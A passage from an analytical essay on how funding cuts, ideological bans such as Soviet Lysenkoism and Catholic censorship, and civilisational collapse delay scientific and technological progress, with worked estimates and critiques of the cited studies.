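The data are too thin to settle how the First World War and the Depression affected progress in computing. Nordhaus found 32 calculating technologies from before 1940, but considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates of a single early machine's performance differ by as much as a factor of three. Even at Kurzweil's rate, a threefold error equals just over three years of progress, so it could hide most of the effect of a world war.

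Charts of this kind look smooth partly because they cover a huge range. AI Impacts' *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* suggests that a long-run chart can be meaningful even if each point is wrong by up to a factor of a thousand, because the whole trend covers ten or fifteen orders of magnitude. With a doubling every two years, a thousandfold error is equivalent to twenty years of progress. A reader can therefore use such a chart to rule out a halt of half a century, but not a delay of five years.

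Even with better data, the chart wouldn't show where the line would have been without a pause. The pause would appear as a small step, followed by a line with the same slope as before. A steady trend also doesn't mean that progress needs no effort. Jones found that Moore's law depended on more and more research.

Progress was not steady in peacetime either. Computing prices fell more than twice as fast in 1985–1995 as in the decade before, and Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown that began in the 1960s or 1970s. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the fall in computing costs has slowed again since the mid-2010s.

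### The cuts since 2025

The second Trump administration has tried to cut federal research spending by enough to reverse much of the growth in funding that began with the war. According to ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), the administration's budget request for 2026 would have cut the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, by about 40%, to about $27 billion, and closed some of its institutes. By May 2025, the government had also reportedly ended more than 2,100 NIH grants worth about $9.5 billion.

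The White House justified its NIH budget request by accusing the agency of wasting money, supporting risky research and promoting dangerous ideologies. It also wanted to shrink the federal workforce. Critics see these policies as an attack on science. Grawert (2026) argues in *The Cost of the Trump Administration’s Attacks on Research Funding* that arbitrary cuts and interference with agencies' independence could set technology, health care and the economy back by decades.

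Congress has not enacted cuts of this size, but some fields have still lost funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in most fields, had the same research budget in 2026 as in 2024, about $7.2 billion. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, finds that the six traditional research divisions lost 16%. The social sciences lost 40%, biology 27% and engineering 17%, while a newer division that promotes commercial technology gained 46%. Congress had directed that no division should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level. Widder has spent his career arguing for NSF funding, but others can check these budget figures.

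Agencies have also not spent all the money Congress gave them. In *How Trump Is Dismantling America's Scientific Research Machine*, Flavelle (2026) reported in October that the NSF had withheld more than $1 billion. The Energy Department had lost more than 1,000 scientists and technical staff, and the military's research laboratories were struggling to replace people who had left.

The next budget is still undecided. In November 2026, the Senate's spending committee proposed modest increases for the NSF and NASA's science programmes, while the House committee backed cuts of 20% for the NSF and 17% for NASA's science programmes (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

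By a rough calculation, budget cuts alone would take a long time to cause the "decades" of delay that Grawert mentions. If a field depended entirely on the NIH, and a 40% cut reduced its research input by the same proportion, it would lose 0.4 years of research each year and take 25 years to fall a decade behind. Fields that also receive money from industry or other countries would fall behind more slowly. A few years of cuts could set a field back decades only if they also caused a large, lasting loss, as the dismissal of scientists did in Germany. Departures from federal laboratories are therefore more worrying than a one-year budget cut of the same percentage.

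### Which drugs would a smaller NIH have missed?

In a 2025 paper, Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat, who also worked on the OSRD study, tried to measure what a 40% cut would remove. They imagined that the NIH had been 40% smaller from 1980 to 2007. Panels of scientists score NIH grant applications, and the economists used those scores to identify the lowest-ranked 40%, the "at-risk" grants that a smaller agency would presumably have turned down. They then searched the patents on 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 for links to these grants.

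Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* reports that 14 drugs had patents that directly acknowledged support from at-risk grants, and that more than half of the drugs studied had patents that cited research from at least one such grant. Particle News' *Science study links over half of new drugs to NIH research* gives the share of drugs in each group.

| Link in the drug's patents | To any NIH funding | To an at-risk grant |
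|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges financial support | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| Cites research that the grant paid for | 59.4% | 51.4% |

Among the affected drugs, Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH* lists Gleevec, a breakthrough cancer treatment, and the HIV medicine Truvada.

The 51.4% figure attracted the most attention, but it would be high almost regardless of how useful the at-risk research was, because a drug's patents can cite many papers and the drug counts if just one of them came from an at-risk grant. For example, if each drug that cited NIH work cited papers from four grants, and 40% of grants were at risk at random, then $1 - 0.6^4$, or 87%, of those drugs would have a link to an at-risk grant. The actual proportion is also 87% (the 51.4% of drugs with such a link divided by the 59.4% that cited any NIH work).

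Direct acknowledgements are rarer but more informative. About 40 drugs had a direct acknowledgement of NIH support, and for 14 of them (35%) this included an at-risk grant. If the review panels had been good at picking the research that leads to drugs, the lowest-ranked 40% of grants should have contributed to far fewer. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few drugs, but it gives little reason to think that the NIH could have cut its lowest-ranked grants with little harm to medicine.

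None of these links proves that a smaller NIH would have prevented a drug from being developed. A scientist who lost a grant might have found money elsewhere, or another laboratory might have made the same discovery a few years later. A patent may also cite a background paper that the inventors could have done without. Azoulay and his colleagues assumed that every institute would take the same percentage cut, but a real government could cut some more than others. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* quotes their conclusion that there were "extensive connections" between medical advances and the at-risk research, but that conclusion doesn't show how many drugs would have been lost.

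The method also misses some losses. It leaves out vaccines, medical devices and drugs made from living cells, and it can't trace knowledge that passed between people without a citation. Some at-risk grants will have trained students who later developed drugs with other funding. The study also does not estimate the average delay to a new drug, which would be the useful number for a forecaster.

*What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (Good Science Project, 2025) gives a rough idea of how long the effects of a cut take to appear. The grant applications it describes date from 1980 to 2007 and the drug approvals from 2000 to 2023, so the midpoints of the two periods are 18 years apart. The economists chose these periods, so this is not a measured lag, and individual drugs will have taken much more or less time. But if 18 years is typical, the grants that the government cancelled in 2025 would have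 contributed mainly to drugs approved in the early 2040s. Forecasters can largely ignore the cuts when predicting new drugs for 2030, because most of the research behind those drugs already exists, but they need to account for the cuts when predicting new drugs for 2045. Nobody will be able to check the 2045 forecast against approvals for nearly two decades.

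## Soviet genetics and Catholic censorship

Governments and churches can also slow research by deciding which ideas scientists may hold. The Soviet Union outlawed genetics in 1948. Catholic authorities banned books and prosecuted dissent across much of Europe in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Historians have studied the Soviet ban through what happened to its victims, and economists have studied the Catholic campaign by comparing cities.

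### The ban on Soviet genetics

Soviet genetics had a good reputation abroad in the 1920s, and several foreign geneticists went to work in the Soviet Union. Nikolai Vavilov, the leading Soviet geneticist, travelled to about 50 countries to collect seeds for plant breeding. The government supported genetics because it expected better harvests.

Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, claimed that chilling the seeds of winter crops and sowing them in spring would greatly increase yields. He also claimed that the treatment changed the plants' heredity, which geneticists already knew to be false. Stalin's forced collectivisation of farms had led to hunger, and officials wanted quick results. Lysenko offered new crop varieties in two or three years, while geneticists offered them in four or five. In 1931 the government ordered farms to use his method without the thorough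 testing that experts had advised. By 1935 the method had proved laborious and sometimes harmful, as Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky recount in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (2019). Lysenko blamed the failures on enemies.

Many of the deaths came before the ban. Between 1936 and 1938 the state shot 12 of the 52 members of the national academy of agricultural sciences, and Lysenko became the academy's president in 1938. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. At least 10 leading researchers at his plant institute were shot or died in prison, 12 more spent years in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs. But schools and universities still taught genetics, and biologists kept criticising Lysenko.

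That ended with a week-long session of the academy in August 1948, which about 700 people attended. Stalin had reviewed Lysenko's speech in advance. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In closing, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, so nobody could safely disagree with it. Three of the eight recanted at once and four did so later. The last, Joseph Rapoport, refused and could not return to science for ten years.

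The education minister then ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's doctrine. They dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors. Including demotions and removals from leadership posts, the total reached several thousand. Moscow State University lost the entire staff of its departments of genetics and Darwinism. Ministries closed laboratories elsewhere, though Borinskaya and colleagues do not say how many. Officials also destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that geneticists used in experiments. The campaign spread to physiology, cell biology and microbiology. Party ideologists also planned a session against quantum physics and relativity, but dropped it because nuclear research mattered to the military.

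Some genetics survived under another name. The breeder Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to produce a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but at the 1948 session he credited it to Lysenko's kind of biology. Vavilov's brother Sergei, the president of the Academy of Sciences, publicly endorsed Lysenko and in return was allowed to run the purge of his own institutes, which lost fewer people than the universities.

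### How long recovery took

The ban loosened in stages after Stalin died in 1953. Leningrad State University took back biologists it had expelled, and lectures on genetics resumed there in 1955. That year more than 300 scientists, including heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's control of biology. Physics institutes began hosting genetics laboratories in 1956 and 1957. But Nikita Khrushchev, the new Soviet leader, also supported Lysenko, and genetics did not fully return to teaching and research until the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964.

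The Soviet ban on genetics lasted 16 years, but the damage lasted much longer because Lysenko's followers still headed departments and a few whole universities, where they trained more followers. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the agricultural academy's 1948 session, ran the academy from 1965 to 1978. German departments had a similar problem after the Nazi dismissals.

Nobody seems to have measured when Soviet genetics caught up. Borinskaya and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the consequences still persisted because several generations of biologists had grown up under Lysenko's doctrine, and that the ban had forced Soviet biologists to use methods at least half a century old. Neither statement is based on a comparison of Soviet publications or discoveries with another country's, so "half a century" describes how outdated the methods were rather than how long Soviet genetics was delayed.

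### Discoveries that moved elsewhere

The ban did not noticeably delay the most famous discovery in the field. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in Cambridge in 1953, five years after the Soviet session. Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins in London and Linus Pauling in California were working on the same problem, so someone else would probably have solved it soon if Watson and Crick had not. The discovery also weakened the ban because, according to Borinskaya and colleagues, it made the absurdity of Lysenko's ideas clear even to people outside biology.

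Researchers often make the same discovery independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples. Genetics has several. Botanists in the Netherlands, Germany and Austria reported Gregor Mendel's forgotten laws of heredity within a few months in 1900. Rapoport was one of the first to cause mutations with chemicals, but Charlotte Auerbach had found the same effect independently in Edinburgh, and work on it continued in the West while he was shut out of science.

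A list of discoveries made by more than one person can't show how often another researcher could replace one who was lost, because it leaves out every discovery that only one person made. The researchers on the list also weren't fully independent, since they had usually read the same journals. A disruption that stops the exchange of results, like the boycott of German science, could delay all of them at once.

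How much other countries protect a field from one country's ban depends on how much of the research they do. Suppose a ban cuts one country's research in a field by 90% for 16 years, while research elsewhere carries on as before.

| Country's share of world research in the field | World loss if no work is duplicated | World loss with an exponent of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 research years | 0.9 research years |
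| 50% | 7.2 research years | 4.8 research years |

If no work is duplicated, the country with the ban loses more than 14 research years of its own in every case. The last column adjusts for duplicated work using the exponent from the ideas equation. Independent discoveries are one visible form of that duplication. A ban in one research centre matters a great deal if only two or three centres in the world can do the work.

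The DNA example also makes this argument look stronger than it is, because Soviet geneticists had been strongest in crop diversity, breeding and the spread of genes through populations, whereas finding the structure of DNA depended heavily on X-ray images. Nobody can tell whether the ban delayed results in those fields, because there is no record of when they would otherwise have arrived. Foreign discoveries also did little for Soviet farms while officials forbade anyone to apply them.

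Other countries can't keep a banned field of research going if they ban it too. Bulgaria and China persecuted geneticists after 1948, and almost all socialist countries required schools and universities to teach Lysenko's biology. East German biologists mostly ignored it, and laboratories in Western Europe and America were outside Stalin's control. Catholic rulers in early modern Europe controlled a larger share of the places where people did science than Stalin did.

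### Scientists in Catholic and Protestant cities

The Counter-Reformation, the Catholic response to the spread of Protestantism after 1517, was most intense between about 1550 and 1700. Spain was its leading power and ruled nearly 45% of Western Europe's city dwellers around 1600. After discovering Protestant cells at home in 1557 and 1558, the Spanish authorities made possession of banned books punishable by death, issued a comprehensive list of them and forbade Spaniards to study at foreign universities.

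In *The Counter-Reformation, Science, and Long-Term Growth*, Cabello (2024) measured the effect on science by using Wikidata biographies to calculate the number of notable scientists born per resident in each city. He then compared how this rate changed from the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries to the seventeenth in different kinds of city, adjusting for factors including location, language group, population growth, early printing and the presence of a university.

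| Type of city | Compared with | Cities in the sample | Shortfall in scientists per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Catholic rule | Other Western European cities | 649 | 45% |
| Under Catholic rule | Nearby Protestant cities | 172 | 52% |
| Under Spanish rule | Cities across the Dutch border | 75 | 42% |
| Home to an inquisition tribunal | Nearby Catholic cities | 171 | 30% |

(Cabello gives logarithmic differences, converted here to percentages.)

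Catholic and Protestant cities differed in many ways besides censorship. Cabello's best evidence that censorship held back science is the timing. In Germany, the two groups of cities had similar numbers of scientists per resident until about 1520, and diverged after the emperor banned Luther's works in 1521. Spain kept pace with Britain and the Netherlands until the laws of 1558 and 1559, then fell sharply behind. France followed a path like Spain's until 1598, when its king granted Protestants toleration, and then pulled ahead. A fixed difference in wealth or culture would not produce breaks at three different dates.

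The Low Countries come closest to an experiment. Their revolt against Spain began in the south in 1566, but Spain reconquered the south and failed to hold the north, largely because of geography and the route its troops took from Italy. Antwerp was the region's leading birthplace of scientists in the sixteenth century but a minor one in the seventeenth. However, many educated people left Antwerp for the Protestant north, so migration accounts for part of the difference between south and north. Across Europe, Cabello finds that migration explains little of the decline.

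Many historians of science reject the claim that the Counter-Reformation did serious harm. They point out that direct clashes like Galileo's trial were rare, that Jesuits taught and practised science, and that centuries of anti-Catholic propaganda have distorted the record. Propaganda could affect who gets a biography, but it explains less well why Catholic cities with a tribunal fell behind Catholic cities without one. However, the locations of tribunals were not random, so the tribunals may not have caused that gap.

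Nepotism may also explain part of the gap. *Nepotism vs. intergenerational transmission of human capital in Academia (1088–1800)* finds that 49.8% of the scholars it covers at Catholic institutions published nothing, compared with 13.3% at Protestant ones, and links the difference partly to nepotism. If Catholic universities hired professors' sons for reasons unrelated to the Counter-Reformation, the comparison between Catholic and Protestant cities counts some of the damage from nepotism as damage from repression. However, nepotism doesn't easily explain the sudden break in Spain.

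### Banned books and safer subjects

While the Soviet campaign and the Nazi dismissals removed people, Catholic authorities relied more on banning books. In *Freedom of the Press?*, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021) measured how well the bans worked. They matched 2,118 banned authors to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. For each list of banned books, they compared banned authors with permitted ones, city by city, in the decades before and after the list appeared. Because both groups had books printed in the same cities, lasting differences between cities can't explain the result.

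The University of Paris issued the first formal list of banned books in 1544. Before then, a city within 500 km of Paris had a 2.3% chance per decade of printing any given author who was soon to be banned. The list cut that chance by 1.5 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to permitted authors. The first lists from Louvain and Venice cut the equivalent chance by about half and three quarters, respectively. The Paris result measures whether a city printed an author at all, although Becker and colleagues describe it as a fall of over two thirds in the number of books. Their estimate for the number of editions is larger and much less certain. Spanish printers had rarely printed these authors even before Spain's first list, probably because they already feared the Inquisition.

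The figures cover all banned authors, most of whom did not write about science, and a book that disappeared from one city could reappear in another, as when printing of Luther's works moved towards the Protestant north-east. Becker and colleagues also find that cities that printed banned authors attracted more notable people, but lively, tolerant cities might have done both without one causing the other. The 2021 version also reports faster population growth in these cities, but a 2023 revision omits this result.

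Fear of censorship can suppress more science than official bans do. Cabello reports that most of the scientific books the Spanish Inquisition confiscated were not on its current list of banned books, so obeying the list did not keep booksellers and readers safe. Science fell from nearly 2% of Spanish printing when the first comprehensive list appeared in 1559 to 0.2% in the decade after the list of 1630. René Descartes considered burning his papers when he heard of Galileo's condemnation, even though he was living in the Dutch Republic, beyond the Inquisition's reach.

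Catholic universities kept appointing scientists at about the same rate as Protestant ones, but those scientists published less and became less famous. Fear may have led them to choose safer questions within their fields. The Jesuits, for example, opposed infinitesimals, the basis of calculus. Cabello considers the evidence for such a shift still weak. Catholic scientists had also lost books and foreign contacts. About half of Spanish researchers had visited foreign universities before 1559, and almost none did afterwards. Because the Spanish laws took effect together, nobody can say how much of the decline came from fear and how much from isolation.

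How a field recovers depends on the kind of damage. Printers can reissue a banned book within months, and researchers can return to a subject once they trust that it is safe, but a field that has lost its teachers must train new ones. Soviet genetics suffered censorship, fear and the loss of teachers at the same time.

### Effects that lasted for centuries

Catholic cities began a slow recovery after 1700, when rulers relaxed religious controls. Cabello estimates that, relative to their populations, they still produced 38% fewer notable scientists born in the nineteenth century than other cities, after adjusting for education, institutions and geography. He attributes much of this to new rounds of repression. Spain, for example, revived its Inquisition to fight the ideas of the French Revolution, and science declined most in the cities with tribunals. For a forecaster, this means relaxing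 a ban may not remove the risk if the laws and institutions behind it survive.

Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021), in *The long-run effects of religious persecution*, collected data on more than 67,000 Spanish Inquisition trials from 1480 to 1820 and compared Spanish municipalities by how active the Inquisition had been there. Municipalities where it was more active have weaker economies, less education and lower trust today. An earlier study, Vidal-Robert (2014), *Long-run effects of the Spanish Inquisition*, found that a thousand additional trials were associated with urbanisation rates 3% to 5% lower.

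Inquisitors chose where to work, so the places they targeted may have differed from other places from the start. A simple comparison would understate the harm if they preferred rich towns, where they could confiscate more, and overstate it if they preferred towns already in decline. Drelichman and colleagues find that the effects persist after they add controls, but two centuries of later history separate the last trials from the modern data. Neither study measures research, so their figures can't be converted into lost years of research.

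### When every centre restricts research

Cabello finds that growth in the number of scientists slowed in Europe as a whole as it collapsed in the south. If the Counter-Reformation had only pushed science northwards, growth should have sped up in Protestant Europe. Protestant authorities also censored books and persecuted dissenters, and cities that were almost entirely Calvinist fell behind other Protestant ones. In the abstract of another paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science and religious dogmatism* (2024), Cabello adds that science sped up again when it became more secular during the Enlightenment.

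This evidence is weaker than the comparisons between cities, because there is no similar Europe without a religious revival to compare against. The seventeenth century also had long wars and outbreaks of plague, which may have contributed to the slower growth in the number of scientists. That slower growth did not prevent some of the most important discoveries in history, including those of Galileo and Newton.

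Cabello thinks Protestants did less damage mainly because they were too divided to enforce a single doctrine. He argues that if they had been as well organised as the Catholics, modern science might never have taken off. That is speculation, but his data suggest that places outside Catholic control did not make up for what the south lost.

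## Recovery of technology after a collapse

In the cases so far, research continued somewhere. Soviet biologists could catch up by reading foreign journals, and many of the chemists whom Germany dismissed went on working in Britain and America. A nuclear war or pandemic that wrecked every leading research country would leave nobody to catch up with. It could also destroy existing knowledge, so a recovering society would have to repeat old research before adding to it.

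### How a population loses a skill

Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia. When European explorers arrived, the island had about 4,000 people and a toolkit of about 24 items. Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. Earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools and probably cold-weather clothing, but their descendants no longer did. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich blamed the losses on the small number of people left to learn from one another.

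In his model, each of $N$ learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Copying is hard, so the most common result falls short of the original by an amount $a$. The results also vary, with a spread $b$ (unrelated to the exponent in the ideas equation), and a few lucky or inventive learners do better than the person they copied. More learners means a better best performer, who on average stands $b \ln N$ above the population's average skill. The next generation starts from that person and again loses something in copying. The average loss is $a - 0.577b$, a little less than the most common one, because the few very good results pull the average up. Average skill therefore changes each generation by

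$$\Delta \bar z = -a + b\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Skill holds steady when this equals zero, which happens at a population of

$$N^{*} = e^{\,a/b - 0.577}$$

For a skill with $a/b = 7$, the break-even population is $e^{6.423}$, or about 620 learners. For a harder skill with $a/b = 9$, it is about 4,550. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for any given craft, after leaving out children and perhaps older people and assuming that each craft belonged to one sex. A population of that size would keep improving the first skill and gradually lose the second. (Henrich describes a pool of 4,000 as enough to improve the harder skill slowly, but by his own equation it falls just short.)

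This fits the odd fact that Tasmanian stone tools became finer while bone tools slowly disappeared. At one site, people left one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago, the ratio was one to fifteen, and bone tools vanished about 3,500 years ago.

Nobody has measured $a$ or $b$ for a real craft, though Henrich hoped that experiments would. The break-even figures therefore show how the model behaves, but a forecaster can't use them to estimate the population below which people in a surviving town would forget how to make steel.

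### The dispute over Tasmania

Dwight Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argues that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for the work they did, and that they probably dropped some skills because they changed how they got their food. Henrich's original paper compared the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar place and had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous and traded ideas with the mainland. The comparison counts against the view that such tools were useless on a cold coast, although it covers very few societies.

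Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute the archaeological evidence for technological loss in Tasmania. They accept only the bone point as an artefact that Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one took a few simple steps, such as breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making baskets, canoes and waterproof shelters, which were harder to make. If isolation had destroyed the most difficult skills first, these should have disappeared before bone points did.

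Critics also object that the result depends on learners copying the best person available. In simulations where children copy only their parents, or everyone copies the most common behaviour, population size has no consistent effect on skill. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, had already answered a similar complaint from Read. He argued that letting everyone find the best teacher makes skills easier to keep, so if the model still produces losses, a more realistic one should produce more. His original paper also let learners copy a parent some of the time, which slowed the change but did not alter the break-even population.

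That last result rests on an unstated assumption that children lose no skill on average when copying a parent. Suppose instead that they lose as much as when copying an expert, and that half of all copying is from parents. The break-even population for $a/b = 7$ then rises from about 620 to about 380,000. (This is an illustration and comes from neither side.) Under these assumptions, few prehistoric societies could have kept such a skill, so the result depends heavily on how people actually learn.

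In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that children usually learn from their parents first and later copy people who are visibly more skilled. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups built up more skill, and some in which small groups lost it. These experiments are better evidence that group size affects skill than anything from Tasmania. They left the Tasmanian case for a separate paper.

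The statistical evidence tends to support critics of the theory that larger populations have more complex tools or culture. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as environmental risk, and only two supported the theory. Henrich and colleagues object that these studies counted the people in each group, when the theory concerns everyone who shares information, including neighbouring groups. They are right about the theory, but it is hard to test because few researchers have measured the size of that wider population. The effective population, which is what matters for the theory, can also be much smaller than a headcount. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* finds that it falls substantially when many people learn from one person.

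Researchers still disagree about whether population size drives cultural complexity. Read's later reply, *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, maintains that the Tasmanian data still don't support the model, and *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution*, by Read and Andersson, rejects population size as the driver. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* mentions a possible compromise, that population size matters more among farmers than among hunter-gatherers. Both of the positive studies that Vaesen and colleagues counted were of food-producing societies, and most survivors of a modern catastrophe would probably have to farm.

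Survivors would also have books, which the model leaves out. A learner with a good manual isn't limited to what the best living teacher knows, so one bad generation doesn't have to pass its mistakes to the next. But many practical skills are never written down, and small groups could lose those in the way Henrich describes.

### What survivors would have, and lack

Luisa Rodriguez, who researches global catastrophes, made the most detailed attempt to estimate recovery times. She wrote an unfinished draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts were probably substantially wrong. She assumes survivors have fallen back to hunting and gathering, which is much worse than what most nuclear wars would probably cause.

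A catastrophe that killed 90% of people would leave about 800 million, and one that killed 99.9% would leave about 8 million. Survivors would still have many books. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 700,000 of them in countries that neither have nuclear weapons nor belong to a nuclear alliance. About 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries.

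Abandoned cities would supply survivors with refined metal, engines, generators and tools, saving them years of work as well as materials. Engineers needed 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement to make the first precise metal screw thread, but a survivor who finds a good lead screw can use it to cut many more precise threads. Prisoners of war built radios from razor blades, pencils and cigarette-pack foil, and in the 1980s a machinist built a metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

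Trade would be harder to replace. Rubber grows in only a few tropical places, so people elsewhere would need ships and a seller to make new tyres. Miners have taken most of the sulphur from easily reached volcanic deposits, so survivors would have to get it from pyrite, which takes more chemistry. A fair amount of easily mined coal remains. In 2018, a single surface mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation and supervised Rodriguez's research, has argued that an industrial revolution without any coal would be very difficult at best.

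Specialists might be the worst loss. Books don't teach surgery or glassmaking well, and seeing a finished object doesn't always help either. Rodriguez notes that Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for centuries without being able to make the material. Distance would make the shortage worse. If survivors lived in isolated groups of 5,000, for example, with the same proportion of learners as Tasmania, each group would have 1,000 to 1,250 learners for each craft. In Henrich's model, that is enough for the skill with $a/b = 7$ but far too few for the one with $a/b = 9$.

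### How long recovery might take

Rodriguez expects farming to return within years if the climate allows it, since people in several parts of the world invented it independently after the last ice age. She expects industry to take longer because it has arisen only once, roughly 10,000 years after farming began. Her best guess is that going from farming to industry would take 10,000 years if history ran again. Her pessimistic guess is 90,000 years, which assumes that humanity was lucky and only 10% of re-run histories would have industrialised as early as ours.

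She then asks how much faster survivors would go than the first farmers did.

| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, but depleted natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge from books and objects | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

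Multiplying the low figures gives 2.7 and multiplying the high ones gives 90. (According to a note in the draft, she added the figures, but her results match multiplication.) Dividing 10,000 years by these numbers gives her main estimate of 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years gives 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, the factor she calls very speculative. Without it, the main estimate would be about 1,100 to 18,000 years. The main estimate also leaves out the role of chance in her starting point, which is how long industry would take to arise without any help. She gives a 90% interval of 500 to 30,000 years for that, and dividing those figures by the same speed-ups gives 6 to 11,000 years. One commenter on the draft expected survivors to be well into twentieth-century technology within ten years. I think the estimate is useful for showing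 that recovery could plausibly take centuries, though nobody can say how many.

Estimates of recovery time also depend on what counts as recovery. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* says that the term has no standard definition and proposes the point at which a civilisation could again cause its own collapse. Rodriguez writes of regaining current technology, but her starting figures are for the time to an industrial revolution. Getting from the Industrial Revolution to present technology took more than two centuries the first time.

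Rodriguez estimates a 97% to 99.99% chance that humanity would eventually recover. She bases this on the chance that a natural disaster would wipe out humanity before then, using a rate below 1 in 870,000 per year. Her figure assumes that people who survive long enough will succeed, so it isn't a full estimate of the chance of recovery. It is also sensitive to the extinction rate. Under her more cautious limit of 1 in 14,000 per year, a population that needed 33,000 years to recover would have only about a 9% chance of lasting that long. Her table gives 32%, which doesn't match her stated assumptions. She has since become somewhat more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for a very long time.

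In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at about 95% if survivors have coal that is easy to reach and about 90% if they don't. By these estimates, using up that coal doubles the chance of failure. Both figures are his personal judgement and assume that knowledge and enough people survive. *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video script based on his chapter, says that returning to today's level could take centuries. In a comment on the script, Haydn Belfield, who also wrote a book chapter on the subject, said he thought it unlikely that a collapse would end in extinction or become unrecoverable.

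Rodriguez's draft thanks MacAskill for guidance and Belfield for research and conversations, so the three are not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

*Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, by Seth Baum and his co-authors, describes the kinds of path that civilisation could follow over the very long run, including several in which a catastrophe destroys industry or farming and people may or may not rebuild. For a forecaster, this is a reminder to ask how far society falls before asking how long it takes to recover. Rodriguez's figures apply to survivors who have lost farming, and would be far too pessimistic for a country that still had tractors and power stations but could no longer import spare parts.

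### Why advanced chips could come last

A recovering society could have electric light long before it had modern computer chips. A generator needs magnets, wire and something to turn it, and one competent workshop could make it. No single country makes an advanced chip from start to finish. Each of these industries has to work at the same time:

| Industry | Where the main suppliers are |
|---|---|
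| Very pure quartz, for the crucibles in which silicon melts | United States |
| Silicon wafers | Japan, Taiwan, Germany |
| Chip design software | United States |
| Blank plates for the masks that carry a chip's pattern | Japan |
| Machines that print the pattern with extreme ultraviolet light | Netherlands |
| Mirrors and lasers for those machines | Germany |
| Light-sensitive coatings | Japan |
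| Machines that deposit, etch and inspect each layer | United States, Japan, Netherlands |
| Purified gases and chemicals | several countries |
| Chip factories | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| Memory and packaging | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan |

Each row has its own suppliers. The printing machine alone has about 100,000 parts. It makes light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and it directs that light with mirrors because glass lenses would absorb it. Many of the machines also contain chips, so a society that had lost all its chipmaking could not rebuild them from the drawings alone. It would have to make cruder chips first and use those to control better machines. Factories also need steady electricity, extremely pure water and enough customers to cover their costs.

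A technology that depends on a long chain of industries takes longer to recover than the average industry in the chain, because it has to wait for the slowest one. Suppose that ten of these industries start rebuilding together and each takes 20 years on average, with recovery times that are independent and vary widely (following an exponential distribution). The last one will be ready after about 59 years on average. It would take longer if some industries could not start until others had finished, or if one disappeared again while the rest were catching up.

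Specialisation makes such a chain both productive and easy to break. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, a modelling study, finds that dividing a population into specialist guilds may let it maintain more skills but makes losing them more likely, because fewer people know each one. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues more generally that some kinds of complexity make a society fragile enough to be a source of catastrophic risk. Neither measures how long a chip industry would take to rebuild.

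The time needed to repeat lost research is another reason to expect a slow recovery. Jones found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort by about 2010 as in the early 1970s. If effort grew smoothly over those 40 years, the last ten years took about half of the total, and a society limited to the early-1970s level of effort would need about 235 years to repeat all of it. Surviving papers, patents and sample chips would shorten this a great deal by showing which ideas worked. They would help less with the many production techniques that firms keep secret or that engineers learn only on the job.

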